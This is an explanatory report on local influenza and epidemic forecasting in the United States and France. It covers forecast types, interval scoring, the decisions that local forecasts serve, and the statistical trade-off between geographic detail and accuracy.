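# Local epidemic forecasts for public-health decisions: choosing geographic detail and weighing it against accuracy

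## Local epidemic forecasts: what they predict and how they are scored

An epidemic forecast gives the probabilities of different future values of a disease measure. A local forecast covers a county, a city or a hospital catchment instead of a whole state or nation. Most US forecasts cover states and the nation, but many of the people who might act on them, such as county health officers and hospital managers, work in smaller places. The timing of an epidemic in one of those places can differ from its timing in the state as a whole.

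*Local Influenza Forecasts Outperform State-Level Forecasts in the United States* (Kim, Pasco and colleagues, 2026) compares local and statewide flu curves over three seasons. In the winter of 2023–24, flu's share of emergency department visits in the hospital region around Des Moines peaked nine weeks before it did in Iowa as a whole, and the local peak was 13% lower. Anyone in Des Moines who planned staffing around the statewide peak would have been about two months late.

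The nine-week gap is an extreme case. On average, local peaks came at about the same time as state peaks and reached about the same height, but some came more than five weeks early or late, and some were up to 2.8 times higher or lower than the state's. The gap can also exaggerate how different the two places were, because when a season has two humps of nearly equal height, a small difference decides which one counts as the peak.

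### Forecasts, nowcasts, trend estimates and scenarios

Health agencies publish several kinds of model output that look similar on a chart, usually a line with a shaded band, but are used to answer different questions. Suppose an official wants to know about flu in one hospital region on a Wednesday in December.

The latest data understate how much flu there is now because reports arrive late. *Modeling across different time horizons*, a handbook chapter from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), warns that this delay can make cases seem to fall while they are rising. A nowcast estimates the present level by correcting for the reports still to arrive. It uses past delays to estimate current ones, so it works best where delays are stable. CDC's *Practical Modeling Concepts for Public Health Video 4* (2026) points out that delays are often unstable early in an outbreak.

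A trend estimate shows whether flu is growing or shrinking, most often using the reproductive number, Rt, which is the average number of people each infectious person now infects. At an Rt of 1.2, ten infectious people infect twelve others and the epidemic grows; at 0.8, they infect eight and it shrinks. Rt doesn't show how many people are infected, so a region with a handful of infections and a region with full hospital wards can have the same Rt. CDC now also makes trend estimates for areas smaller than states.

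An epidemic forecast estimates, for example, how much flu there will be in two weeks. Lutz, Huynh and colleagues (2019), in *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*, define a forecast as a quantitative, probabilistic statement about something not yet observed, conditional on the data so far. The horizon, or how far ahead a forecast looks, is usually one to four weeks.

A scenario projection estimates what would happen under a stated assumption, such as fewer people taking the vaccine, and can cover a whole season. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health's *Comparative Guide to Seasonal Influenza Modeling Tools* gives the example of projecting hospital admissions and deaths if vaccine uptake among older adults fell by 10%, 20% or 30%. These are not predictions that uptake will fall. Evaluators can compare a forecast with what happened, but if uptake held steady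 that season, they have little evidence of whether the 30% projection was any good.

In practice, the line between a nowcast and a forecast is less clear than these definitions suggest, because forecasters count the horizon from different starting points. In CDC's flu forecasting contests of the 2010s, data for week 50 came out in week 51, and teams used them in week 52. The "one week ahead" target was therefore week 51, which was already over. "Two weeks ahead" was the current week, and only the three- and four-week targets were in the future, by one and two weeks. A more recent project, the Flu MetroCast Hub, counts the current week as zero. An official who hears that a forecast is accurate "at two weeks" therefore needs to know which week the count starts from.

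### Which measures, and for which places

Forecasters of respiratory disease mostly predict emergency department visits, hospital admissions, reported cases or deaths. Deaths lag well behind infections. Case reports come sooner, which is why Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, considered case forecasts potentially more useful for action than death forecasts. Until the pandemic, most flu forecasts predicted outpatient visits for influenza-like illness, a measure that includes people with flu-like symptoms whether or not they have flu.

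The main measure in local flu forecasts is now the percentage of emergency department visits due to flu. CDC's National Syndromic Surveillance Program derives it from patients' complaints on arrival and diagnosis codes at discharge. In the unusually early 2026 season, *Outbreak Outlook* (Rivers, 2026) put the national figure at 2.2% in mid-November, up from 1.7% a week earlier and 0.4% in the same week of 2025. National averages can conceal much higher rates in some groups, such as children aged 5 to 11 in Texas, for whom flu accounted for 13% of emergency visits.

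Local forecasters like to use a percentage of visits because it needs no population figure. To turn a count of admissions into a rate, they must know how many people a hospital serves, and Kim and colleagues note that working this out generally takes patient-level records, which are hard to obtain consistently. But a percentage does not measure burden directly. A hospital manager needs to know how many patients will come, and 5% of visits is fewer people in a quiet week than in a busy one. The percentage can even rise because people with other complaints stay at home.

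Epidemic forecasts in the United States can cover the nation, one of ten federal health regions, or a state. Below the state level, recent flu work most often uses the Health Service Area (HSA), one or more neighbouring counties that form a largely self-contained hospital catchment. Rockland, New York, is a single-county HSA, but most metropolitan HSAs include several counties. States also draw their own units. North Carolina, for example, tracks flu in seven groups of adjacent counties. The country has 3,143 counties and county equivalents. Cities and neighbourhoods are smaller still, and neighbourhoods are often defined by postal code. From here on, "granularity" means how small the forecast areas are.

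The available data limit how local a forecast can be. The public emergency department figures for HSAs that Kim and colleagues used cover about 68% of US counties, but those counties hold only 43% of the population.

### From a national contest to metropolitan forecasts

In the early 2010s, the United States had many flu models but no good way to compare them. According to the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, most teams published months or years after the season they had modelled, and they used different targets and measures of success. CDC responded with the "Predict the Influenza Season Challenge" of 2013–14. Teams forecast the season's start, peak timing, peak height and duration for the nation and its regions, and revised their forecasts as new data came in. A Columbia University team led by Jeffrey Shaman won, according to CDC's *Flu Activity Forecasting Website Launched*.

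The contest became an annual exercise called FluSight. From 2014–15, teams also forecast the weekly level of influenza-like illness. In 2017–18, four years after the regional forecasts began, CDC added pilots for individual states and for hospital admissions. Outside the programme, Shaman's group had already made real-time forecasts for 108 US cities.

The first attempt to forecast every US county at once came during the COVID-19 pandemic. From July 2020, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a collaboration between academic modellers and CDC, collected weekly case forecasts for all 3,143 counties. In several surges, reported cases rose above the forecast range in most places, and CDC stopped posting the case forecasts in December 2021. State forecasts also failed in those weeks, but Lopez and colleagues found that most teams did worse, relative to a simple comparison forecast, in small counties than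 in large ones.

The pandemic also changed flu forecasting. People sought care differently, and a clinic visit for cough and fever could now just as well mean COVID-19. FluSight therefore switched in 2021–22 to forecasting hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed flu, as Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*. Hospitals in every state reported these admissions, but forecasters had almost no past data to learn from. By 2025–26, roughly 30 teams contributed each week, and CDC coordinated forecasts of both emergency department percentages and admissions.

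*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) compared statistical models, transmission models and machine learning across ten of these seasons and found that no type was consistently the best. CDC's own ensemble, a forecast made by combining several models, ranked among the best every year.

All of this was at state level or above. The Flu MetroCast Hub, which teams at the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Massachusetts Amherst run with CDC backing, applied the same approach to smaller areas. epiENGAGE's *Flu MetroCast Hub 2025-2026 Guidelines* called for weekly forecasts from November 2025 to May 2026, covering the current week to three weeks ahead. The initial list covered metropolitan areas in eleven states, the seven North Carolina regions and New York City. The guidelines also included a contingency plan because a federal government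 shutdown that autumn had paused the CDC data on which nearly all the forecasts depended. New York City had its own data, so its forecasts could go ahead.

Work on national forecasts continues. In October 2026, CDC presented a new forecasting tool for respiratory viruses (WSB-TV, *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever*, 2026). The tool is supposed to predict flu peaks up to three weeks early. Whether that helps Des Moines depends on whether the predicted peak is the city's own or that of a larger area.

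### Intervals, coverage and the baseline

A forecast of "5% of visits in two weeks" is of little use without a measure of its uncertainty, because 5% give or take half a point calls for different preparations than 5% give or take four points. Forecasters therefore supply prediction intervals, which are ranges that should contain the later observed value with a stated probability. An 80% interval of 3% to 7% leaves a 10% chance that the observed value will be below 3% and a 10% chance that it will be above 7%. The median lies within the interval, and the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below it.

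Coverage is the share of observed values that fall inside the prediction intervals, and for 95% intervals it should be close to 95%. It has to be measured over many weeks and places, because even a well-calibrated 80% interval should miss the outcome about two weeks in ten. When Kim and colleagues forecast flu visits one week ahead in 173 large HSAs, the 95% intervals from local data contained the outcome 91% of the time. Intervals from state data, applied to the same HSAs, contained it 59% of the time, so they missed about two outcomes in five instead of the expected one in twenty.

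Coverage is a flawed measure of forecast quality because an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the outcome but gives the user no information. It also doesn't measure how far outcomes fall outside the interval. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) uses two models from the 2016–17 flu season to show how coverage can mislead. One model's 80% intervals contained 88% of outcomes, while the other's contained all of them. The second model was further from the 80% target, but its forecasts did better on the fuller score described below.

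Users also need a baseline, a simple forecast to compare with, which usually assumes that next week will be like this week. FluSight's baseline carries the last reported value forward and puts an interval around it. Such a baseline is hard to beat when disease levels change little from one week to the next, as they often do. Mathis and colleagues found that only six of 23 models beat FluSight's baseline in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 did the year after. In 2025–26, 12 of 39 models beat it in every jurisdiction, according to CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026).

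### The weighted interval score

FluSight used to score forecasts by the probability they gave to the actual outcome, so teams had to divide the possible outcomes into bins and assign a probability to each. This worked for the percentage of clinic visits. But COVID-19 counts ranged from a few in one place to many thousands in another, and nobody could quickly define sensible bins for them. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub instead asked for a median and a set of intervals, which required a different score. The weighted interval score (WIS), now in general use, measures forecast error and penalizes both wide intervals and missed outcomes, so lower scores are better.

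It starts from the score of a single interval. Let the interval run from a lower end l to an upper end u, let y be the observed value, and let α be the probability that the interval leaves outside, so that α = 0.2 for an 80% interval. Then

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearer end, if y lies outside)

The first term is the width of the interval. The second is zero if the interval contains the outcome, and otherwise grows with the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval. Because this term is divided by α, the penalty for a miss is larger at higher confidence levels. It is ten times the distance for an 80% interval and 40 times for a 95% interval.

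The WIS combines K such intervals with the error of the median m:

WIS = [ ½ × |y − m| + (α₁/2) × IS₁ + … + (α_K/2) × IS_K ] / (K + ½)

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub used 11 intervals, from 10% to 98%. With no intervals, the WIS is the distance between the median and the outcome, so one can read it as an ordinary error that also accounts for the stated uncertainty. It is in the units of the data, here percentage points.

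Suppose a forecaster expects flu to cause 5% of emergency visits, with an 80% interval of 3% to 7%, and the figure turns out to be 9%. The interval is 4 points wide and the outcome lies 2 points above it, so the interval score is 4 + (2/0.2) × 2 = 24. The median was off by 4, so the WIS with this one interval is (½ × 4 + 0.1 × 24) / 1.5 = 2.93. A second forecaster has the same median but a wider interval of 2% to 10%. This interval contains the outcome, so its score is just its width, 8, and the WIS is 1.87. The table also shows the scores if the figure is 6% instead.

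| 80% interval (median 5%) | Observed | Interval score | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–7% | 9% | 24 | 2.93 |
| 2–10% | 9% | 8 | 1.87 |
| 3–7% | 6% | 4 | 0.60 |
| 2–10% | 6% | 8 | 0.87 |

Both forecasters made the same central guess, so their scores differ only because one was more confident. The confident one scores better by 0.27 in an ordinary week but worse by 1.07 in the week of the surge, which cancels the gains of about four ordinary weeks. A forecaster whose intervals are far too narrow can therefore look excellent through a quiet autumn and then score badly when flu takes off, which is also when officials are most likely to be relying on the forecast.

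Making an interval wider than the forecaster believes it should be also worsens the expected score. Raising the upper end of an 80% interval by a tenth of a point adds 0.1 to the interval score every week and subtracts 1 in each week when the outcome lies above the interval. The change improves the average score only if the outcome lies above the interval more than one week in ten, but a forecaster who reports an 80% interval accurately already expects that to happen one week in ten. So a forecaster who wants the best average score should report what they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". FluSight's older scoring was not proper for several years because it gave credit for near misses.

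When the forecast is a count, the WIS grows with the size of the numbers, so big states and bad seasons produce higher (worse) scores. The FluSight ensemble's average WIS rose from about 14 admissions in 2021–22 to about 52 in 2022–23, but there was far more flu in the second season, and the baseline's score also rose, from 17 to 68. Evaluators therefore report the relative WIS, roughly the model's score divided by the baseline's, with values below 1 meaning that the model did better. The ensemble's relative WIS improved slightly, from 0.82 to 0.77. Percentages of emergency visits are less affected by this problem, which is another reason local forecasters favour them.

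The WIS also penalizes a miss above the interval as much as an equal miss below it. These misses are seldom equally bad for a hospital, because a shortage of beds can lead to deaths, while empty beds cost money. Bracher and colleagues acknowledge that the right score may depend on how different errors affect the people who use the forecast, and they suggest studying what those people want.

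## Local decisions a forecast can serve, and what each needs

Whether overestimating or underestimating flu is worse depends on how the forecast will be used. A county that sends out an unnecessary vaccination reminder loses very little, but a hospital that cancels a week of operations for a surge that never comes harms the patients who were waiting. It therefore makes sense to identify the decision before asking how local and how accurate the forecast has to be.

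The table lists six local actions. Lead time is the time between deciding to act and the action taking effect. The figures are approximate and vary by place.

| Action | Who decides | Over what area | Lead time | What they need to know | Cost of acting wrongly or late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital staffing and surge beds | Hospital capacity managers | One hospital or hospital group | Hours to open overflow beds; weeks for agency nurses; months for seasonal hiring | Number of inpatients, especially the plausible high end | Late: patients wait for beds and surgery stops. Needless: idle staff, cancelled operations |
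| Moving supplies between sites | Hospital groups; county or state health departments | All the sites that share a stock | Days to weeks | Which sites will need more than others | One site runs out while stock expires at another |
| Vaccination outreach | County or city health departments, clinics | Neighbourhoods with low uptake | Three weeks or more, including two for immunity to develop | Time left before the peak | Late: people catch flu before the vaccine protects them |
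| School or care-home measures | School districts, care-home operators, sometimes the state | One building or one district | Days | Chance of crossing a set limit | Late: the outbreak is already inside. Needless: lost lessons and wages, isolated residents |
| Public messages | Health department staff | County, metropolitan area or state | Days | Direction, rough timing of the peak | Needless: people take the next warning less seriously |
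| Mosquito spraying | Mosquito control districts | City blocks or neighbourhoods | About a week | Where infected mosquitoes are | Late: more human infections. Needless: wasted money and insecticide |

### Hospital beds and staff

For *US Hospital Capacity Managers’ Experiences and Concerns Regarding Preparedness for Seasonal Influenza*, Harris, Rak and colleagues (2021) interviewed the people who manage beds at 53 US hospitals about the severe flu season of 2017–18. All reported strain. Hospitals opened overflow units, brought in agency and travelling nurses, and moved nurses between hospitals in the same group. Some made overtime compulsory or cut back planned surgery. One hospital had about 48 patients in isolation at once, more than it had private rooms, so it turned shared rooms into single ones, which left it with fewer beds while demand was high.

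These steps take very different amounts of time. For *An Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Predicting Emergency Department Overcrowding*, hospital staff helped choose how far ahead to predict, settling on six hours for calling in extra staff and opening overflow rooms, and 24 hours for scheduling staff and deciding whether to divert patients. A weekly flu forecast is too coarse for either. At the other extreme, one manager interviewed by Harris and colleagues was already hiring travelling nurses for the next season, and another used quiet months to train nurses for more demanding wards. Epidemic forecasts are useful between these extremes, for decisions about agency shifts, staff leave and planned surgery over the next two or three weeks.

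Even then, the manager has to convert the forecast into a number of beds. Suppose a region has 6,000 emergency visits a week and a forecast puts flu at 6% of them, or 360 visits. If one hospital treats a third of these patients and admits 15% of them, it will admit 18 people a week. If they stay for five days each, they will occupy about 13 beds at any one time (18 × 5/7). A prediction interval of 4% to 9% corresponds to 9 to 19 beds, so the hospital might need one ten-bed overflow unit or two. This range assumes that the total number of visits, the hospital's share, the admission rate and the length of stay are known exactly.

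Planning for one hospital from a statewide forecast adds uncertainty, because the forecast must first be translated into numbers for that hospital. *Forecasting hospital-level COVID-19 admissions using real-time mobility data* notes that during the pandemic, administrators needed to know the amount, type and timing of the resources they would need, but had no clear way to make this translation from city or state projections.

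For planning beds, the high end of the forecast may be more useful than the median. *Forecasting ward-level bed requirements to aid pandemic resource planning* compared statistical forecasts for COVID-19 wards with the capacity hospital staff had planned. The upper end of the 95% interval was about twice as accurate as the staff's plans. But a forecast can only improve a plan that people carry out, and one manager told Harris and colleagues that surge plans were in place but people did not follow them.

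### Supplies, vaccines, schools and messages

Moving supplies is the action that most clearly needs local forecasts, because a state average doesn't show which site should get more. The forecasts may not need to be very accurate. Suppose a health department has 1,000 courses of antiviral medicine for two regions with the same number of emergency visits, and local forecasts put flu at 8% of visits in one and 2% in the other. Dividing the stock in proportion gives 800 courses to the first and 200 to the second. If the true figures are 12% and 3%, both forecasts are too low, but the right split is still 800 to 200. An error that affects every site by the same proportion doesn't change the split, though it could badly mislead someone deciding how much to buy.

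*Toward accurate prediction of pediatric epidemic disease patient volume*, a study of the Chaoshan region of southern China, proposes using forecasts for purchasing as well, so that a hospital neither runs out of the flu drug oseltamivir nor throws away expired stock. Managers could use the same forecasts to decide when to raise staffing from one or two people to three or four. The researchers mainly measured the model's accuracy, however, and acknowledge that better accuracy does not automatically make a forecast more useful.

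Forecasts are harder to use for vaccination outreach. A flu vaccine takes about two weeks to give protection, and the Flu MetroCast Hub forecasts three weeks ahead. If a county needs a week to set up a clinic, the people it vaccinates become protected just as the forecast period ends. A forecast of rising flu can still justify a last push, particularly if the peak is some way off. A map of vaccine uptake by neighbourhood will usually be more useful than a forecast for deciding where to put the clinics.

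Schools and care homes need an answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether flu will pass the level at which a county asks care-home visitors to wear masks. A regional forecast can give the probability that it will, but it can't identify which building will have an outbreak. The first sick residents are better evidence of that. How high the probability must be to justify acting depends on the action. Masks for visitors are cheap, whereas closing a school makes children miss lessons and parents lose wages. Lutz and colleagues included school closures in their 2019 list of possible uses of forecasts, but only for pandemics.

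Officials need to know only the direction of the epidemic for many public messages, such as a reminder to stay home when ill. *New Local Epidemic Trend Estimates* (2026), a notice from NACCHO, the association of county and city health officials, reports that CDC was piloting trend estimates for individual HSAs in spring 2026, covering COVID-19, flu and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). Telling people that the worst is over is riskier, because it requires a forecast of the peak.

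### Mosquito control

Mosquito control decisions can require very detailed forecasts. Keyel, Gorris and colleagues (2021), in *A proposed framework for the development and qualitative evaluation of West Nile virus models*, asked four mosquito control districts in Louisiana, Illinois and Texas which decisions they routinely make about the mosquito-borne virus. Districts generally decide each week which city blocks or neighbourhoods to treat for larvae or spray for adult mosquitoes. They make hiring decisions monthly or seasonally for the whole district, often before the season starts.

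The researchers then checked 13 models against these decisions. Many predicted a county's cases for the whole year, which can suggest whether the year will be good or bad but doesn't help decide where to send a spray truck. Only three had fine enough detail in both space and time to guide spraying, and nobody had developed or validated any of them for that purpose. The comparison covered only scale, so a model with the right scale might still be too inaccurate to use.

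California uses a risk index to guide mosquito control. The index is the average of scores from 1 to 5 for signs such as temperature, mosquito numbers, infected mosquitoes and dead birds. Emergency planning starts at 2.6 and the epidemic response at 4.1. Agencies usually leave out human cases during the season because the reports arrive too late. The index does not predict how many people will fall ill, but a district doesn't need that number to choose where to spray.

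For spraying, then, replacing a state forecast with a county one gains almost nothing. The benefit comes only once the forecast distinguishes between neighbourhoods.

### What officials ask for

Local officials say they want more detail. *Enhancing local public health decision-making* (2025) combined a brief survey with two rounds of focus groups among 16 local health officials and clinicians in a mid-sized metropolitan area in the north-eastern United States. Participants described using forecasts alongside other information to choose interventions, plan communication and allocate resources, mainly to prevent disease and prepare health services. They asked for surveillance data for smaller areas, social and demographic data on the population, and tools that would reduce the time they spent gathering information.

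The study included only 16 people from one area, so it can't show how common these wishes are. People who want a finer forecast also might not act differently if they had one. But the request to save time could conflict with the wish for finer detail, since a separate forecast for every neighbourhood could easily make the work take longer.

Some state and territorial health agencies also want local forecasts. Poulin and Taylor (2024), in *Supporting Health Department Decision Makers with Disease Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics*, surveyed 28 of these agencies in spring 2023 and found that 19 used forecasts. Of the 18 that answered a further question, ten used forecasts and other outbreak analysis routinely and eight only in crises. One agency asked for county forecasts if possible and state forecasts at least. Another found state forecasts useful but wanted methods for places with few people,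 because "public health is local".

Several requests concerned decisions rather than detail. One agency said it often had to decide when to open surge capacity and when to close it. Another wanted forecasts to include the points at which official guidance would change. One thought models that compare interventions were more practical than predictions of disease.

Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, found much the same internationally. They surveyed 143 people, most of whom had taken part in COVID-19 policy discussions, and interviewed 13. Forecasts helped most with yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to order more tests. Respondents most often reported the projected effect of an intervention (65%), followed by the epidemic's peak (64%) and the number of people infected, or prevalence (62%). Projecting the effect of an intervention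 takes a scenario projection, because an ordinary short-term forecast does not give that effect, however local it is.

Some decisions in the survey depended on local detail. In Malawi, for example, forecasts that distinguished between townships helped officials place treatment centres. In high-income countries, the most common complaint, reported by 30% of respondents, was that forecasts were not relevant to the local context. The researchers recruited partly through modelling networks, so these respondents were probably more familiar with forecasts than most officials are.

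### Why many agencies don't use forecasts

Lack of awareness was part of the problem in the 2010s. Doms, Kramer and Shaman surveyed 39 US public health practitioners in 2015 for *Assessing the Use of Influenza Forecasts and Epidemiological Modeling in Public Health Decision Making* (2018). About two-thirds knew that flu forecasts existed, fewer than half used models of any kind, and one in five had direct contact with modellers. *Using “outbreak science” to strengthen the use of models during epidemics* reports that 67% in the same survey thought models should be more relevant to public health questions.

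By 2019, CDC was including flu forecasts in its public messages and leadership briefings and sending them to state and local officials every week. Lutz and colleagues, who included CDC staff and state and local epidemiologists, hoped forecasts would also guide hospital staffing and supplies. But they had no quantitative data on how recipients used the forecasts.

More recent interviews show that even officials who know about forecasts can have good reasons not to use them. *Assessing Public Health Capacity for Infectious Disease Modeling* (2025) draws on interviews with 23 staff of three state and six local health departments in Montana, Utah and Washington. Local staff said that modellers often combine several jurisdictions to get enough cases, but the result then doesn't apply to any one of them. If the modellers keep the jurisdictions separate, the staff said, the counts are so low that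 officials don't trust the predictions.

Staffing is a more basic obstacle. One state official said that the entire health department in some counties might be one half-time nurse. Another worried that tools can reduce an agency's capacity if they try to do too much and don't give users enough access. Some rural departments still receive case reports by fax. Privacy rules can also stop a department from sharing counts below 11, which are the most common counts in a small county.

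Local departments also spend much of their effort managing individual cases, while state departments concentrate on surveillance. Forecasts are little help with individual cases. For example, knowing how many cases to expect in two weeks doesn't give staff the phone number they need to reach an infected person. Everyone in the study had some experience with models, so departments with none may face even greater difficulties.

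Forecasts can also be unavailable when officials most want them. The 2022–23 flu season began unusually early and intensified quickly, and observed hospital admissions fell outside the prediction intervals more often than expected. CDC did not start publishing its forecasts until January 2023, when they had become more reliable (Borchering, 2024, *Responding to the Return of Influenza in the United States*). Withholding unreliable forecasts was reasonable, but a hospital that had built its staffing plan around them would have had none to use during the steepest part of the season.

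### When finer geography adds nothing

A state that will take the same action everywhere, such as placing a single vaccine order or setting a uniform rule for hospital visitors, needs only a forecast of the state total. Local forecasts help with such decisions only if they add up to a better estimate for the state. State officials need local forecasts when their action can differ between places. *CalCAT* (Linton and León, 2026) reports that California's state government used regional projections of intensive care capacity for its stay-at-home order in the winter of 2020–21, because the order applied region by region.

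A local forecast is also unhelpful if the action takes longer than the forecast horizon. The main public flu dashboards listed in the University of Minnesota School of Public Health's guide as of March 2026 forecast two or three weeks ahead. That is too short for a hospital signing winter staff contracts in August or a mosquito district hiring for the summer. Scenario projections cover the whole season, but the only public flu tool of this kind in the guide gives only state-level projections, so local planners must rely on those and on past seasons.

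Finally, some officials have no power or money to act. One example from the interviews in Montana, Utah and Washington is a model that includes masking where the health department is not allowed to require it. One agency in Poulin and Taylor's survey named a lack of social and political will to prevent COVID-19 as a barrier to using forecasts. Hospitals can run out of options too. One manager told Harris and colleagues that hospital staff had already used every space they could think of.

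A forecast may still help such places request resources. One agency in Poulin and Taylor's survey used maps of the future spread of insect-borne diseases to argue for funding. The agency gave lower priority to forecasts of how disease would change over time, except during outbreaks.

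## Why smaller areas are harder to predict

A small area has few cases, so its figures can change a lot from week to week by chance. These chance changes largely cancel out across a state, but the state figure averages places that may have quite different amounts of flu. An official who needs a figure for one area therefore has to choose between a noisy local figure and a steadier one for a larger area.

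### When the state figure is more accurate

Suppose an area records n emergency visits a week, each with probability p of being due to flu. Here p is the area's underlying level of flu, which tends to carry over into the next week. The recorded share of visits due to flu differs from p by chance, just as ten tosses of a fair coin often don't give exactly five heads. If the visits are independent, the expected squared difference is p(1 − p)/n, which shrinks as the number of visits grows.

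The alternative is to use the state's share, which comes from so many visits that its own chance error is negligible. If local levels differ from the state's by a standard deviation t, using the state figure for a local area has an expected squared error of t², however many visits the area records. The two errors are equal when

p(1 − p)/n = t², or n = p(1 − p)/t²

The local figure is more accurate than the state figure only above this break-even number of visits. With p = 4% and t = 1 percentage point, the break-even is 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.01² = 384 visits a week. The table gives typical errors (the square roots of the squared errors) in percentage points.

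| Visits a week | State figure | Local figure, pure chance | Local figure, three times the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 2.40 |
| 384 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| 1,152 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

The last column is there because flu visits are not independent. A child with flu infects siblings and classmates, who may then visit the same emergency department. If this makes the variance of the counts three times what pure chance would produce, the break-even also triples, to about 1,150 visits. The factor of three is only an illustration, but some extra variation should be expected. Penn, Laydon and colleagues (2022) proved in *Intrinsic Randomness in Epidemic Modelling Beyond Statistical Uncertainty* that, under a mild condition, the number of infections always varies more than a purely random count with the same average, even without superspreaders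 (people who infect unusually many others).

Emergency departments are often near or below these break-even points. *Mapping influenza activity in emergency departments in France using Bayesian model‐based geostatistics* covers three weeks of December 2016 in which French emergency departments averaged 462 visits a week with a recorded diagnosis, and a quarter had about 212 or fewer. Flu's national share of these visits rose from 0.80% to 1.69% in one week. At an average department, that is a rise from about four flu patients to about eight. Even if visits were independent, a department of this size would record no rise about one time in seven.

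The break-even also depends on how much flu there is. In the example above, local levels typically differed from the state's by a quarter of the state level (1 point out of 4). If that proportion holds when flu causes only 1% of visits, t is 0.25 points and the break-even rises to 1,584 visits. Local figures are therefore least reliable early in the season, when officials are deciding whether to prepare.

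### From estimating a level to predicting a change

This simple model estimates the present level of flu, but a forecaster has to predict how it will change. Suppose the unpredictable part of the change over the next few weeks adds a typical error of 2 points to both figures. With 5,000 visits, the local figure's error rises from 0.28 to 2.02 points and the state figure's from 1.00 to 2.24. The local figure's error is still smaller, but by 10% instead of 72%. This may be one reason why Kim and colleagues found that local forecasts had less of an advantage at longer horizons. The change can also differ between places, so the state figure may be falling while local flu is still rising.

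The model also treats t as fixed, but places differ most when the epidemic reaches them at different times, and a city with half its state's population can't differ much from the state average. Forecasters can also combine the two figures instead of choosing one, using partial pooling, which gives the local figure more weight where there are more data.

There is some evidence that small places are also harder to forecast. White and León (2026), in *Forecastability of infectious disease time series*, measured how much regular pattern a season's data contain, from 0% for random noise to 100% for a perfectly regular wave. For hospital admissions across California counties and US states, scores fell as populations got smaller, levelling off at about 10% in the smallest places. In the 2022–23 COVID-19 season, Idaho scored 10% and the whole country 30%. For percentages of emergency visits, the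 relationship with population was much weaker, which is encouraging for local flu forecasts.

White and León think that larger places score higher because their noise averages out, not because disease spreads differently there. But the link between population and score depends partly on how they prepared the data. When they used weekly instead of daily reports, it was statistically significant in only one of four comparisons.

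### How a national figure hides separate epidemics

The French flu alert shows the opposite problem, pooling too much. Sentinelles, a network of volunteer general practitioners, reports cases of flu-like illness every week. A single national alert goes out when the rate stays above a threshold for two weeks, and hospitals may respond by postponing operations and freeing beds. *Classification of spatiotemporal data identifies limitations of epidemic alert systems* (Polyakov, Souty and colleagues, 2017) re-examined 31 seasons to see whether the national curve described one epidemic. The study grouped regions whose weekly figures rose and fell together, then repeated the analysis on 10,000 randomly altered copies of the data to check that noise had not produced the groups.

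In eight seasons the country's regions split clearly into two groups, and in another 11 the split was more debatable. In some seasons, only 32–41% of regions had an epidemic when the national alert went out. In 2015–16, for example, the epidemic began three to four weeks later in one group than in the other, so a hospital in the later group that cancelled operations at the alert would have acted almost a month early. In 1997–98 the two groups started within a week of each other but peaked five weeks apart.

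France's 96 departments, the smallest areas used, typically had about 500,000 people but only three to five reporting doctors each, and the noise in their figures hid the trends. The 22 administrative regions worked better. The n in the break-even formula is the number of recorded visits, not residents, so a much smaller US county could have more reliable figures than a French department if all its hospitals reported.

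Abeliuk, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability limit of partially observed systems*, worked out what happens when a surveillance system records only a fraction q of cases. If the true weekly count is X, the variance of the recorded count is

q² × variance of X + q(1 − q) × mean of X

The first term reflects real rises and falls in cases, and the second is noise from recording only some of them. Suppose an area averages 100 cases a week with a standard deviation of 30, and doctors record 10% of them. Both terms equal 9, so half the variation in the recorded figures is noise. If the average and standard deviation are both ten times as large, the terms are 900 and 90, and noise makes up only 9% of the variation. Abeliuk and colleagues also showed that outside signals, such as internet searches about flu, can't fully make up for the lost information.

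Even with the 22 regions, Polyakov and colleagues could not identify the separate epidemics until four to five weeks after the national alert. That is too late to decide when to start preparing, but it can still help decide when to stop. By that point in 2015–16, the epidemic had passed its peak in one group of regions but not nationally.

Sometimes regional detail would not have helped. In 2014–15 influenza behaved as a single epidemic across France, so Polyakov and colleagues call that season's alert timely. But Pelat, Bonmarin and colleagues (2017), in *Improving regional influenza surveillance through a combination of automated outbreak detection methods*, report that it came too late for many hospitals to prepare. Both accounts can be right, because an alert can suit every region equally well and still be late everywhere. The French public health agency responded by making surveillance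 regional and adding a pre-epidemic alert level. The new alert level addresses the lateness more directly.

### Errors in local data

Besides chance error, local data have errors that would remain even with plenty of cases, such as those caused by reporting delays. If one of an area's four equally busy hospitals reports late, a quarter of the data is missing, whereas one late hospital out of a hundred in a state hardly matters. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) examined the nine cases in which the last figure available to forecasters later changed the most, and found that the unreliable data had clearly misled CDC's ensemble. Signs of revision were especially strong in Washington, DC, and Puerto Rico. Testing a model on past seasons with the corrected figures avoids this problem, so the model can look more accurate than it would have been at the time.

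When a hospital starts or stops reporting, the local figure can change even if the amount of disease doesn't. Suppose a children's hospital receives 20% of an area's emergency visits. Flu causes 10% of its visits, compared with 2.5% at the other hospitals, so the area's overall share is 4%. If the children's hospital stops reporting, the share drops to 2.5%, and a forecaster who doesn't know why may conclude that flu is receding. Such gaps are common. US hospitals' reporting of admissions became voluntary after 30 April 2024, and in the French emergency data for 2016–17, about a quarter of visits had no diagnosis code.

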